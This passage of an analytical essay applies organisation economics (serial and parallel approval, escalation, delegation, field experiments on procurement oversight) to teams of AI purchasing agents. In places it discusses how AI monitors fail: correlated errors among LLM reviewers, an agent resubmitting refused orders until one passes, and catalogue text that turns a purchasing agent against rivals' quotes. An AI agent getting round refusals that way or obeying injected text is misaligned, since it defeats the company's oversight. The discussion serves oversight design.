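Control loss concerns how layers affect instructions, but layers also screen proposals on their way up. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986), Sah and Stiglitz compare two ways to arrange a pair of fallible reviewers. In what they call a hierarchy, a proposal needs approval from both reviewers, one after the other. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can approve it, much as an inventor turned down by one firm can try another.

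Suppose two reviewers each approve a good order with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3, and their errors are independent. If both must approve, good orders pass with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and bad ones with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If one approval is enough, good orders pass with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 and bad ones with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Requiring both approvals therefore stops more bad orders but also rejects more good ones.

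The table extends this to longer chains, for 100 good and 100 bad orders. The last three columns give the company's net gain if each approved good order earns it 1 and each approved bad order costs it 1, 3 or 10.

| Rule | Good orders approved | Bad orders approved | Bad order costs 1 | Bad order costs 3 | Bad order costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two reviewers | 96 | 51 | 45 | −57 | −414 |
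| One reviewer | 80 | 30 | 50 | −10 | −220 |
| Two approvals required | 64 | 9 | 55 | 37 | −26 |
| Three approvals required | 51 | 3 | 49 | 43 | 24 |
| Four approvals required | 41 | 1 | 40 | 39 | 33 |

The best number of approvals rises from two to three to four as bad orders become more expensive. When a bad order costs 10, the company does best with a chain that rejects most good orders.

The two-reviewer rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree, which happens with 32 per cent of good orders and 42 per cent of bad ones. If good and bad orders are equally common and equally important, the company should reject orders with split verdicts, because they are more likely to be bad. If the reviewers instead wrongly rejected good orders more often than they wrongly approved bad ones, the company should accept orders with split verdicts.

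Most purchasing orders are presumably good, which weakens the case for a second approval. If only 5 per cent are bad, a bad order must cost more than about 14.5 times what a good one gains before requiring both approvals is better than relying on one reviewer. A slightly overpriced box of toner would not cost that much, but a payment to a nonexistent supplier easily could.

Reviews also take money and time. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows that the best number of levels falls as proposals improve or reviews become more expensive. In the table's middle case, where a bad order costs 3, three approvals are best if reviews are free, but two are best if each review costs a tenth of what a good order gains. A committee whose members all review at once is faster than a chain, but it needs more reviews, because later reviewers in a chain never see orders that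 earlier ones rejected.

These results assume that the reviewers' error rates are fixed. When Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose how strict to be, those in a hierarchy become more lenient because each knows there is another check. In an example where good and bad projects have equal stakes, the polyarchy then does better than the hierarchy when fewer than half of the projects are good, which reverses the earlier pattern. A company can fix an automated reviewer's threshold more easily than a person's, so the results with fixed error rates may apply better to software than to people. They would no longer apply if someone adjusted the thresholds whenever the chain changed.

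Software can also accidentally turn approval in series into approval in parallel. Sah and Stiglitz assume that no reviewer sees the same proposal twice. But a language model may give different answers to the same request, and an agent might resubmit a refused order. If each attempt to get a bad order approved had an independent 0.3 chance of success, 83 per cent of bad orders would get through within five attempts. The company would need to record refusals and make them final, or at least show them to the next reviewer.

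### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

The figure of 0.09 for bad orders assumes that the reviewers judge independently. If they are copies of one model, read the same file and always reach the same verdict, the second reviewer adds only cost and delay. Good orders then pass with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.3, whether the company requires one approval or both.

Real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. If the correlation between their verdicts is ρ, for good and bad orders alike, both approve with probability

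p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the chance that one of them approves. At ρ = 0.5, two required approvals let through 19.5 per cent of bad orders, more than twice the share that independent reviewers would. The second reviewer still helps, but only half as much.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among language models that judge other systems' answers. Across ten judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21, and the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for averaging correlated measurements gives the same result, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. By that formula, even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28 per cent of the comparisons, an analysis that ignored shared errors found one system significantly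 better than another, while an analysis that accounted for them did not. The paper recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find the shared errors before choosing a voting rule.

Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they were more accurate or shared a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models were more alike, even after adjusting for the similarity that accuracy alone would produce. A company that replaced both its purchasing agent and its reviewer with stronger models could therefore see fewer mistakes overall, but its reviewer might catch a smaller share of those that remained.

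Using a reviewer from a different vendor helps less than one might expect, because models from different vendors can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found correlated errors across the two kinds of judge, even with the vendors' higher-tier models. The cause is uncertain. The judges may have learned similar habits in training or may read instructions too literally. But the human raters who supplied the correct answers also disagreed with each other, so some apparent errors may be reasonable interpretations of the task.

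Giving a reviewer different evidence probably makes it more independent than using a different brand of model. A reviewer that checks whether a supplier's bank account matches its entry in the company register can catch a fraud that ten models reading the same forged invoice would miss. A plain program that adds up spending per supplier has little in common with any language model and would have caught the breach of the €1 million limit.

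### Escalating only the exceptions

Layers can also help a firm use knowledge efficiently. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, models a firm in which production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists. This suits a firm that finds it hard to match each problem with someone who can solve it. The firm doesn't have to train everyone to handle rare problems, and specialists don't spend time on routine ones. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, report that early empirical studies support many of the theory's main implications for human firms.

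The theory appeals to companies with many agents for a practical reason: people need to see only the exceptions. If 200 agents each make 30 decisions a day and escalate 2 per cent of them, 120 of the 6,000 decisions reach a supervisor. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 10 hours, which is more than one person's working day.

Each agent in this example needs three minutes of supervision a day. If a supervisor can review cases carefully for six hours a day, her span of control is 120 agents, and the company needs two supervisors. Halving the escalation rate would double the span to 240, while a rate of 5 per cent would reduce it to 48. The span therefore depends on the quality of the agents and the difficulty of the cases at least as much as on the supervisor. If she has more agents than her span allows, orders wait or she spends less time on each check.

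Escalations can also surge far above the daily average. If a large supplier's bankruptcy leads each of the 200 agents to escalate one order, the supervisor faces almost 17 hours of extra work that day. An orchestrator that recognised the common cause could combine the 200 escalations into one question. It could also settle simple escalations itself. If it settled three-quarters of the usual 120, the supervisor would have 30 cases and two and a half hours of work, but she would no longer see the other 90, including any that the orchestrator decided wrongly.

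A low escalation rate can mean that agents are missing exceptions. Suppose that 180 of the 6,000 decisions exceed the agents' competence and the agents recognise only 120 of them. The supervisor's workload stays the same, but 60 decisions a day that should have reached her go through without her review. Because language models are often overconfident, a company should not rely only on agents to judge when to escalate. It can also require escalation when a program detects a new supplier, a changed bank account or an order above €10,000. Checking a random sample of the decisions that agents did not escalate would show roughly how many exceptions they miss.

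Garicano's reason for specialisation applies only partly to software. Training 200 buyers to handle a rare customs problem is expensive, but a company can add the solution to the instructions of 200 agents at once. Each answered escalation can therefore become a rule that prevents similar ones, although a mistaken rule would also reach every agent. Escalating a hard case to another copy of the same agent with the same information helps little, so the higher level needs something the lower one lacks, such as a stronger model, better data, or the authority to accept the risk.

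### Google DeepMind's framework for delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a design for agents based on ideas of this kind. Its framework is for deciding which tasks to hand over, to whom, and with how much authority and monitoring. The paper reports no experiment, so its support comes from organisation theory and from known weaknesses of current models.

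Span of control, a concept from management studies, here means the number of agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. That number varies with the task. Critical work justifies closer and more expensive oversight than routine work.

The term "authority gradient" comes from aviation, where it describes a gap in rank, skill or experience large enough to impede communication. A senior pilot may give a vague order because he assumes the junior pilot knows what he means, and the junior pilot may notice a danger but stay silent. Tomašev and colleagues expect similar failures among agents. An orchestrator may give a weaker agent a task that is too hard for it, and the weaker agent may comply because its training favours agreeing and following instructions.

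A zone of indifference is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without examining them. For current models, this zone includes roughly anything their safety training and system instructions do not forbid. A slightly wrong request can therefore pass along a chain of agents without any of them questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough in context to need a challenge or a human check.

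Williamson's measure is limited because a chain with a = 1 would carry out a mistaken order perfectly. Suppose the head of purchasing types 10,000 cartons when she means 1,000. A layer that follows instructions faithfully passes the error on, while a layer that questions unusual quantities catches it but will sometimes hold up a large order she wants. The same agent has to follow instructions and catch errors, and making it better at one can make it worse at the other.

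How strict authority over a task should be depends mainly on whether its actions can be reversed and how easily its results can be verified. Irreversible actions, such as making a financial trade, deleting a database or sending an external email, need stricter authority than reversible ones, such as drafting the email. Tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as open-ended research, need either a trusted agent or expensive oversight, while software can often check a mathematical proof or code. The framework therefore delegates only tasks whose results can be verified and splits any other task into smaller parts.

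The rule on irreversible actions is in tension with the warning from aviation, because the framework calls for steeper authority gradients in the cases where a subordinate's silence would do the most harm. A company could reduce this tension by separating the right to decide from the right to object. For example, the East agent might need two approvals before paying a new supplier, but be free to tell the head of purchasing directly that the payment looks wrong.

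Splitting tasks also adds handovers where intent can be lost, because every new part needs another instruction and another report. Some judgements are also hard to split. The company can verify a supplier's certificate, price and past deliveries separately and still not know whether the firm will survive the winter. Tomašev and colleagues accept that delegation has overheads and would let short, predictable and unimportant tasks skip the full procedure. They don't say how to weigh the benefit of verification against the intent lost through further splitting, and an experiment would be most useful on this question.

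### When another layer is worth its cost

The models arrive at a similar trade-off in different ways. An added layer may stop a bad decision, but it also blocks some good ones, takes time and may change the original intent. If 12 of the company's 240 daily orders are bad, a reviewer with the error rates given earlier passes about 182 good orders and between three and four bad ones. A second, independent reviewer would stop two or three of those bad orders but would also block about 36 of the good ones.

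If blocking a good order costs €20 in delay and extra work, the second review costs about €730 a day, not counting the reviewer's pay. The review is not worth having if the bad orders are overpayments of €200 each, because it then saves about €500 a day. If they are payments of €10,000 to fictitious firms, it saves about €25,000 a day. The company would do better still to send only first payments to new suppliers to the second reviewer.

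Correlation between the reviewers reduces the savings and the number of wrongly blocked orders in the same proportion, so it does not change which kinds of order deserve a second check. However, it can make the benefit too small to justify the second reviewer's time. At a correlation of 0.9, the second reviewer would stop only about one bad order every four days.

Delay can determine how many layers a hierarchy should have, even when reviews take little effort. In the East plant's carton shortage, two successive approvals that take a day each would delay Tuesday's order until Thursday, the day the local firm was supposed to deliver. Two people reviewing the order at the same time could release it on Wednesday.

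Instructions and approvals also need not pass through the same number of layers. The company can send its supplier policy directly to all four regional agents, unsummarized, and still require several independent checks before an irreversible payment. In a human firm, the same managers usually carry instructions down and approvals up, so adding a check often also adds a handover. Software makes it easier to add a check without adding a handover.

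## Evidence from human organisations

In the models of layered approval, reviewers make mistakes but gain nothing by holding up an order. Real overseers sometimes gain from delay, and public purchasing in Pakistan shows what can happen when they do. The work resembles that of the purchasing company, since offices buy paper and cleaning products and someone outside the office has to approve the payment.

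### Purchasing officers in Punjab

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with the government of Punjab, a province of 110 million people. Each government office has a procurement officer who collects quotes and chooses a supplier. After delivery, the officer takes the paperwork to the district branch of the Accountant General, an independent federal agency. The branch can release the payment or demand more documents while the supplier waits, and its power over officers comes mainly from this ability to delay.

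Officers had little reason to worry about price. When the researchers asked officers what would harm their careers, the officers named incomplete paperwork as a severe obstacle much more often than overpaying. VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020), a summary of the experiment for general readers, reports that offices paid between 3.5 and 115 rupees for pens worth 25.

In June 2014 the researchers randomly assigned 688 offices to four groups, and 587 offices in 26 districts took part. One group carried on as before, one received more autonomy, one received performance pay and one received both. Performance pay ran for two years, but the extra autonomy began only in the second year.

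The autonomy treatment gave each officer 100,000 rupees in cash, about $1,000 or a tenth of the average budget, to spend without prior approval. Auditors could still examine these purchases after the end of the financial year. For everything else, the finance department issued a list of the documents that a branch could lawfully demand, so branches could no longer add their own requirements. The researchers also tried to get budgets released more regularly, but could not. Under performance pay, a committee ranked officers on value for money. The top 7.5 per cent received a bonus of two months' salary, the bottom quarter received no bonus, and those in between received smaller bonuses.

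Prices can fall simply because officers have switched to lower-quality goods, such as thinner paper. The researchers therefore studied only 25 generic goods, had officers record the exact features of each item in an online system, and visited offices at random to check the entries. This gave them more than 21,000 comparable purchases.

Autonomy lowered prices by about 9 per cent, with or without performance pay, and officers bought the same kinds and quantities of goods as before. The savings from autonomy alone would have paid for running five schools or 75 hospital beds. Performance pay by itself lowered prices by about 3 per cent, which is too little to distinguish from no effect.

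Effects in individual districts differed widely from these averages. Budgets in Punjab lapse at the end of June, so a branch that approves many purchases in that month has probably kept officers waiting. Bandiera and colleagues used the June share of approvals in the first year, before autonomy began, as a measure of each branch's delays. Where the share was below 22 per cent, autonomy had no effect on prices. The paper gives the largest saving, under the slowest monitors, as 20 per cent in its introduction and 15 per cent in its conclusion. Performance pay showed the opposite pattern. It lowered prices by 6 per cent under prompt monitors but had no effect once the June share passed 48 per cent, because a bonus for officers achieves little when monitors are keeping prices high.

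Suppliers charge more when they expect to wait for their money, but this explains only part of the saving. The cash covered a tenth of the average budget. Even if it spared suppliers a six-month wait, they would have to charge interest of 242 per cent a year for faster payment to explain the whole saving. Officers with autonomy also spent 16 per cent more time on procurement and less of it negotiating with the branch. They cared less whether a supplier could offer credit or help to get a payment approved. The extra time accounts for an estimated 62 per cent of the saving under slow monitors.

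The experiment assigned autonomy to officers at random, so its estimate of the average effect is strong evidence. The comparison between prompt and slow monitors is weaker evidence because slow monitors were not randomly assigned to districts, there were only 26 districts, and the researchers neither planned the comparison in advance nor set the cut-offs of 22 and 48 per cent before seeing the data. The pattern still held in several checks, including one for officers who submitted their bills late. The experiment covered only generic goods, so it is a poor guide to purchases whose quality is hard to measure, such as a consultant's advice.

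### When a monitor raises the price

Bandiera and colleagues explain their results with a model in which the officer and the monitor can each be good or bad. A bad one may be corrupt or merely slow. The table shows the prices they chose to illustrate the model, where 100 is the lowest price at which a supplier will sell.

| | No monitor | Good monitor | Bad monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
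| Bad officer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

A good monitor restrains a bad officer, which lowers the price from 123 to 113. A bad monitor raises a good officer's price to 135 by asking for a bribe or making the supplier wait. The price is highest when both the officer and the monitor are bad, because each wants a share, a problem economists call competing bandits.

At these prices, if half the officers are bad, monitoring lowers the average price only when more than five in six monitors are good. Even if every officer were bad, more than three in five monitors would have to be good for monitoring to lower it. The thresholds depend on the prices, but under the model's assumptions, monitoring never lowers the average price if monitors are no more likely to be good than officers.

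In the same model, autonomy does harm when the monitors are clearly better than the people they watch. Bandiera and colleagues cite cross-country research which found that laws constraining procurement worked in most low-income countries but did damage in richer ones. Yet tight control was expensive in Punjab, which is poor, so a country's income is an unreliable guide to the quality of its monitors.

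The highest prices in the experiment fell under autonomy too. This is some evidence against the argument, which defenders of strict rules can make, that a low average price could hide a few outrageous purchases and that the rules exist to prevent such scandals. But the experiment kept the same staff throughout. Over a longer period, jobs with more freedom might attract more dishonest applicants, and monitoring jobs might attract fewer.

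Bandiera and colleagues suggest checking purchases afterwards, since a monitor who cannot block a purchase has less to offer in return for a bribe. This suits an order for toner, which the company can dispute or return, much better than a payment to a fictitious supplier, where the money is gone by the time of the audit.

They also warn that researchers running an experiment may enforce rules that other people would normally have to enforce. For example, incentive contracts for teachers in Kenya worked when an international charity ran them and failed when the government monitored them. Similarly, a company that tests a new approval process while its best engineers watch may find that the process fails once they stop watching.

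### Inspectors and auditors in Gujarat

Evidence from the Indian state of Gujarat complicates the case for giving overseers less discretion, which Punjab's experience might support. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator. It had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules required, so it chose where to send them.

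*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary from J-PAL, a network that runs field experiments, reports that the experiment covered 960 plants. Each of the 481 plants in the treatment group received at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three a year. The extra visits went to plants chosen at random. The regulator dealt with the other 479 plants as usual.

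Inspections in the treatment group more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When it could choose, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year and might inspect the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

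That estimate comes from simulations. The experiment added inspections and removed the regulator's choice over them at the same time, so the researchers needed a model to separate the two effects. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution. The regulator's judgement was much better than chance, but better measurement would have reduced emissions further.

In the same state, and in some of the same years, another kind of discretion did clear harm. Each plant had to have its pollution checked by a private auditor, which it chose and paid itself. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2019) describes a two-year experiment that took this choice away from some plants. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams rechecked the auditors' measurements.

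The sample was 473 plants, half of them under the new system, according to GlobalDev, a blog about development research. About 29 per cent of the audit reports under the old system contained falsified readings. According to 3ie, an organisation that supported the study, false reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent under the new system, and plants also polluted less. The regulator later rewrote its audit rules along the lines of the new system.

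The new system changed several things at once, and in the second year it also linked auditors' pay to their accuracy. The experiment therefore cannot show how much each change contributed, and a regulator that copied only the random assignment could not count on the full 80 per cent.

Assigning inspections at random made them less effective because the regulator had been using its discretion to find dirty plants. Plants, however, had used their freedom to choose auditors to find lenient ones, and a reform that included random assignment made audits more honest. Before granting the right to make a decision, a company should therefore ask what the holder knows and what the holder would gain by misusing that right.

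### Civil servants and firms

Few governments will assign authority at random, so most evidence comes from comparing existing organisations. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, surveyed management practices in the Nigerian civil service and matched them with independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects. Organisations completed more of their projects where officials had more autonomy, and fewer where management relied more on incentives and monitoring. Rasul, Rogger and Williams, in *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, found both patterns across 3,600 projects in Ghana.

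The engineers' assessments are a strength because officials did not assess their own work. The main weakness is possible reverse causation. A ministry might give more autonomy to departments that already perform well and monitor those that keep failing more closely. The similar results in Nigeria and Ghana do not rule this out, since ministries in both countries could behave this way.

Private firms face a similar choice when conditions suddenly change. Local managers see the change first, which favours delegation, but a crisis can also require painful cuts that no local manager would volunteer. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) tested both arguments on the Great Recession of 2008–09, using data on firms in ten OECD countries and on establishments in the United States. In the sectors hit hardest, firms that had delegated more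 power to plant managers before the crisis did better than centralised ones.

The recession cannot have caused the difference in structure, because the measures of delegation predate it. But firms had chosen their own structures, and a firm with unusually able managers might both delegate more and cope better with a crisis. Aghion and colleagues considered some rival explanations, such as managers' fear of bankruptcy, and the result held. They also accept that decentralisation will be worse in many environments.

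In an earlier version of the paper, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2017) attributed about 15 per cent of the differences in countries' growth after the crisis to how decentralised their firms were. That figure deserves more caution than the comparison of firms, because countries also differed in their banks, budgets and exports. The comparison of firms is more useful for the purchasing company, and it suggests that the East agent's freedom to act would help most in a week when its usual suppliers fail.

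### A laboratory test of reports and decisions

Laboratory experiments can show what each manager knew, what he reported and how others used the report, which field studies rarely can. In Mexico City, 238 students played Alonso and colleagues' two-division game for money. Each of the two managers sent a number describing his local conditions. In one version, the managers sent these numbers to each other and then decided separately. In the other, they sent them to a third player, the headquarters, who decided for both and earned the average of their payoffs. The experimenters also paid players to guess the conditions they could not see, and the guesses showed how much information the messages had carried.

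Players lost points for poor fit and for mismatch, with mismatch weighted at either 25 or 75 per cent. The theoretical losses of information below come from Alonso and colleagues' formulas for wholly selfish managers. The last column shows the weight on mismatch that would best explain what the players did.

| Who decides | Actual weight on mismatch | Information lost, in theory | Information lost, observed | Weight implied by players' decisions |
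|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 25% | 6% | 18% | 3% |
| Managers | 25% | 21% | 43% | 52% |
| Headquarters | 75% | 13% | 40% | 36% |
| Managers | 75% | 16% | 22% | 94% |

Communication followed the theory fairly well. When coordination mattered little, headquarters learned more from the managers than the managers learned from each other. When it mattered more, the managers' messages to each other improved, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that messages to headquarters get worse. The observed loss rose from 18 to 40 per cent, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this prediction.

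The players did not use the messages as the theory predicted. Both headquarters and the managers gave too much weight to whatever they were unsure about. Headquarters controlled both decisions but did not know the local conditions, so it concentrated on fitting the decisions to those conditions and acted as if a mismatch between the decisions hardly mattered. Each manager knew his own conditions but not what the other would choose, so he concentrated on matching the other's decision and acted as if a mismatch mattered much more than it did. When coordination mattered little, headquarters coordinated the decisions worse than the managers did, and the managers fitted their decisions to local conditions worse than headquarters did.

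These errors greatly increased the managers' losses. The two managers in a game together lost an average of 1.90 points a round, compared with 0.51 in theory. Poor decisions accounted for 1.31 of the extra 1.39 points and poor communication for only 0.08, so slightly better messages would have saved few points. The experimenters then ran the high-coordination games with 60 players who could see everyone's conditions. With no doubt about those conditions, players on average no longer showed the bias.

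The players were students who met a new partner in each of the 15 rounds that counted. They could not build a reputation or learn which colleagues exaggerate, the way staff at a real headquarters would over several years. The experiment is better evidence of how people handle uncertain reports than of how any particular firm performs.

### What carries over to AI agents

The cost of delay should be almost the same with AI agents, because a supplier that waits six months for payment will charge for the wait whether a clerk or an agent placed the order. Software can check an order in seconds, so delays will build up wherever a person still has to approve it. Even without any bad intent, a head of purchasing with 240 orders a day to approve could become as slow as the worst branch in Punjab.

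Local knowledge is also valuable in overseeing AI agents when the shared records lack it. Suppose the company's staff have noticed that the West agent often misreads invoices in foreign currencies. They should direct most of their checks to those invoices, much as Gujarat's regulator returned to the plants it suspected. They also need some random checks, which catch fewer faults but can reveal ones that nobody suspected.

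An AI agent that reviews orders can also be a poor monitor if its instructions reward the wrong thing, though it has no motive to hold an order until June. If the company scores the agent on finding missing documents, it may reject a cheap, sound order and pass an overpriced one with perfect paperwork. The company might then adjust its purchasing agents until more of their orders pass, and they could end up favouring suppliers for their paperwork, as some of Punjab's officers did.

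The audit experiment applies most directly because the conflict of interest lies with the firm, whatever technology the auditor examines. A company that chooses and pays the auditor of its own AI agents is in the same position as a Gujarat plant under the old system.

Ordinary bribery should matter less among agents than among officials, because an agent has no use for the money. Two flawed agents in a chain would therefore not each add a markup, though they could still add delay and errors, and the people who write their instructions can still take bribes. Outsiders can also influence an agent without paying it, as when text on the vendor's catalogue page turned a purchasing agent against a rival's quotes. The same text can reach every agent that opens the page, whereas officials have to be bribed one at a time.

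Differences in careers and effort are a more serious obstacle to applying the Punjab reform to agents. Officers with autonomy saved money largely because they put more time into the work. An agent does not hold back effort because a superior annoys it, so the same reform might save a company much less than 9 per cent. The reform could still save some money if an agent has a fixed computing budget and uses much of it to answer requests for documents, since fewer requests would leave more for comparing quotes. The results on bonuses hardly apply to agents, which do not work for a salary.

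None of these studies measured fatigue, but it affects how far their findings apply to AI agents. A human monitor may check the last file of the day less carefully than the first. A software reviewer that starts afresh with each order should not tire, but the people who receive its escalations still will. The reviewer can also lose track of instructions within one long session.

The largest difference is that Punjab's officers were separate individuals. One dishonest officer could overpay without much changing the average over nearly 600 offices. If the same agent ran in all those offices, a flaw in it would affect all of them at once. The finding that autonomy did not produce extreme prices would then be little reassurance, because it comes from many people making different mistakes. The monitors in the 26 districts also differed, so some officers always had a prompt one. If a province used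 a single automated monitor, all its offices would be monitored equally well or equally badly.

Copies are also useful for research because a company can give an agent the same purchase twice in a simulated market, keeping the model, suppliers and prices the same and changing only who has the authority to decide. Punjab's government could not test the same officer on the same purchase with and without prior approval.

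## Controlled experiments on how agent teams are organised

Researchers have compared agent team structures on test tasks while keeping the model and tools fixed. One of the broadest comparisons, which researchers at Google and MIT first published in December 2025 and later extended, covers 260 configurations. Each configuration combines a model, a team structure and a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule).

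### One agent or a team

The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents work without communicating, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds and checks what they return. In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds without an orchestrator. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the agents exchange some messages directly. The researchers tested nine models, from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

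The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change when a team did the same tasks.

| Tasks | Single agent's success | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Office software | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Command-line computing | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
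| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

On financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 35 to 63 per cent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. On the Minecraft tasks, which require planning a sequence of steps, independent teams lowered the success rate from 57 to 17 per cent, a relative loss of 70.0 per cent. Decentralised teams did best on web research, gaining 9 per cent, and on office software, gaining 6 per cent. Across all teams and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3 per cent. The command-line and software repair results are the least certain, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

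Judging from the agents' logs, the results seem to differ so much because some tasks are easier to divide than others. For a question about a merger, one agent can read regulatory news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can study the effect on operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft does not divide this way. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and finished. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting.

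The purchasing company has both kinds of work. Comparing carton quotes from forty suppliers is like the financial task, since several agents can read quotes at once. Dealing with one late delivery is more like the Minecraft task, because an agent has to learn the new date before it can decide whether to buy elsewhere, and a second agent would have little to do in the meantime.

The researchers set out to give every structure the same computing budget, but their figures are inconsistent. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task and a centralised team averaged 27.7, which is compatible with equal budgets if the team's turns were shorter. But the paper also reports that centralised teams had less than a third as many successes per token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes. Since the two succeeded about equally often, they could not have used the same number of tokens. If the teams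 used more computing, some of the gain on financial analysis may come from the extra work rather than the structure.

### The 45 per cent threshold

The researchers fitted an equation to all 260 results to predict when a team would help. In it, the effect of adding agents depends on how well a single agent already does:

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236z

Here z is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect falls to zero at z = 0.17, a success rate of about 45 per cent. Above that level, extra agents tend to do harm, because they have fewer failures to correct but still have to coordinate.

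A team can do worse than a single agent even when the single agent's success rate is below 45 per cent. On the command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded only 34 per cent of the time, yet centralised teams did 19 per cent worse. A team's performance also depends on whether the task splits into separate parts.

The threshold also has weaker statistical support than the paper claims. The paper calls it the most robust finding and cites a p-value of 0.004, but that value belongs to another term in the equation, which shows only that success is higher on tasks where a single agent does well. The term behind the threshold has a p-value of 0.105 once the analysis accounts for the 260 results coming from six benchmarks. Two benchmarks that the researchers added later provide better support, as the threshold matched the outcome for 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairs. The company could use 45 per cent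 as a reason to test a single agent first, but not as a precise cut-off.

The researchers also conclude that teams are at a greater disadvantage on tasks that need many software tools, because messages between agents use up the budget needed to operate the tools. They measure efficiency as the success rate divided by the number of turns relative to a single agent. It falls from 0.466 for a single agent to 0.120 for a centralised team and 0.074 for a hybrid one. However, the term in the equation that combines efficiency with the number of tools is negative. Read literally, this means that efficiency matters less as the number of tools grows, which is close to the opposite of the researchers' conclusion. The term also loses statistical significance under the stricter analysis.

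The raw results are also mixed. Decentralised teams beat the single agent on the office tasks, which involved 16 tools, while centralised teams did badly on the command-line tasks, which involved two. It is plausible that using a team hurts performance on tool-heavy work, but this experiment does not establish it.

The equation picked the best of the five structures for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Its R² on such configurations was only 0.373, so it explained about 37 per cent of the variation in success rates. It could still choose well because choosing a structure only requires ranking the five correctly, while R² also penalises errors in the predicted success rates. A simpler equation that used only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added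 very little.

The 87 per cent figure also applies to new configurations on familiar benchmarks. When the researchers tried three newer models on the web research tasks, the equation predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three, but that team was best for none.

A smaller test within the same experiment compared giving the stronger model to the orchestrator with giving it to the agents below. On web research, teams with the stronger agents and weaker orchestrator scored higher for all three vendors, with 21 per cent against 19 for OpenAI's models, 23 against 18 for Google's and 42 against 37 for Anthropic's. These gaps are only two to five percentage points, but the results give the purchasing company no reason to reserve its best model for the orchestrator.

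### Delegating part of the work

The five structures are separate designs, so comparing them cannot show what happens as a company gradually hands over more authority. To study this, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a scale from 0 to 1 in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*. At 0, a centralised system receives the whole request, plans the work, selects agents and reviews their results. At 1, a decentralised system receives the request, and whichever agent holds it may carry it out, split it or forward it to another agent.

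Between these endpoints, a coordinator breaks the request into units and sends each one at random to either system. At settings up to 0.5, the units are small, and the chance that a unit goes to the decentralised system is twice the setting. At 0.25, for example, half of the small units go there. Above 0.5, the units are larger and the chance starts again from zero, reaching one half at 0.75. The scale therefore changes both the size of the delegated tasks and the share of them that goes to the decentralised system.

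Peng and colleagues tested fifteen settings on five sets of reasoning problems, using the same model and the same five agents throughout. They ran one set again after the agents had gained experience on similar questions, making six cases in total. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over two or three runs.

| Problems | Setting 0 | Setting 0.0001 | Best intermediate setting | Setting 1 |
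|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, varied reasoning | 21.7 | 75.0 | 88.7 (at 0.9999) | 95.3 |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 61.9 | 60.0 | 66.7 (at 0.6) | 48.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, experience from BBH | 66.2 | 82.4 | 85.6 (at 0.5) | 84.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, experience from MMLU-Pro | 70.5 | 83.9 | 84.8 (at 0.25 and 0.5001) | 64.3 |
| RBench-T, graduate-level questions | 55.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 (at 0.5001) | 55.4 |
| SMFR, further reasoning problems | 24.3 | 41.1 | 41.1 (at 0.0001) | 4.2 |

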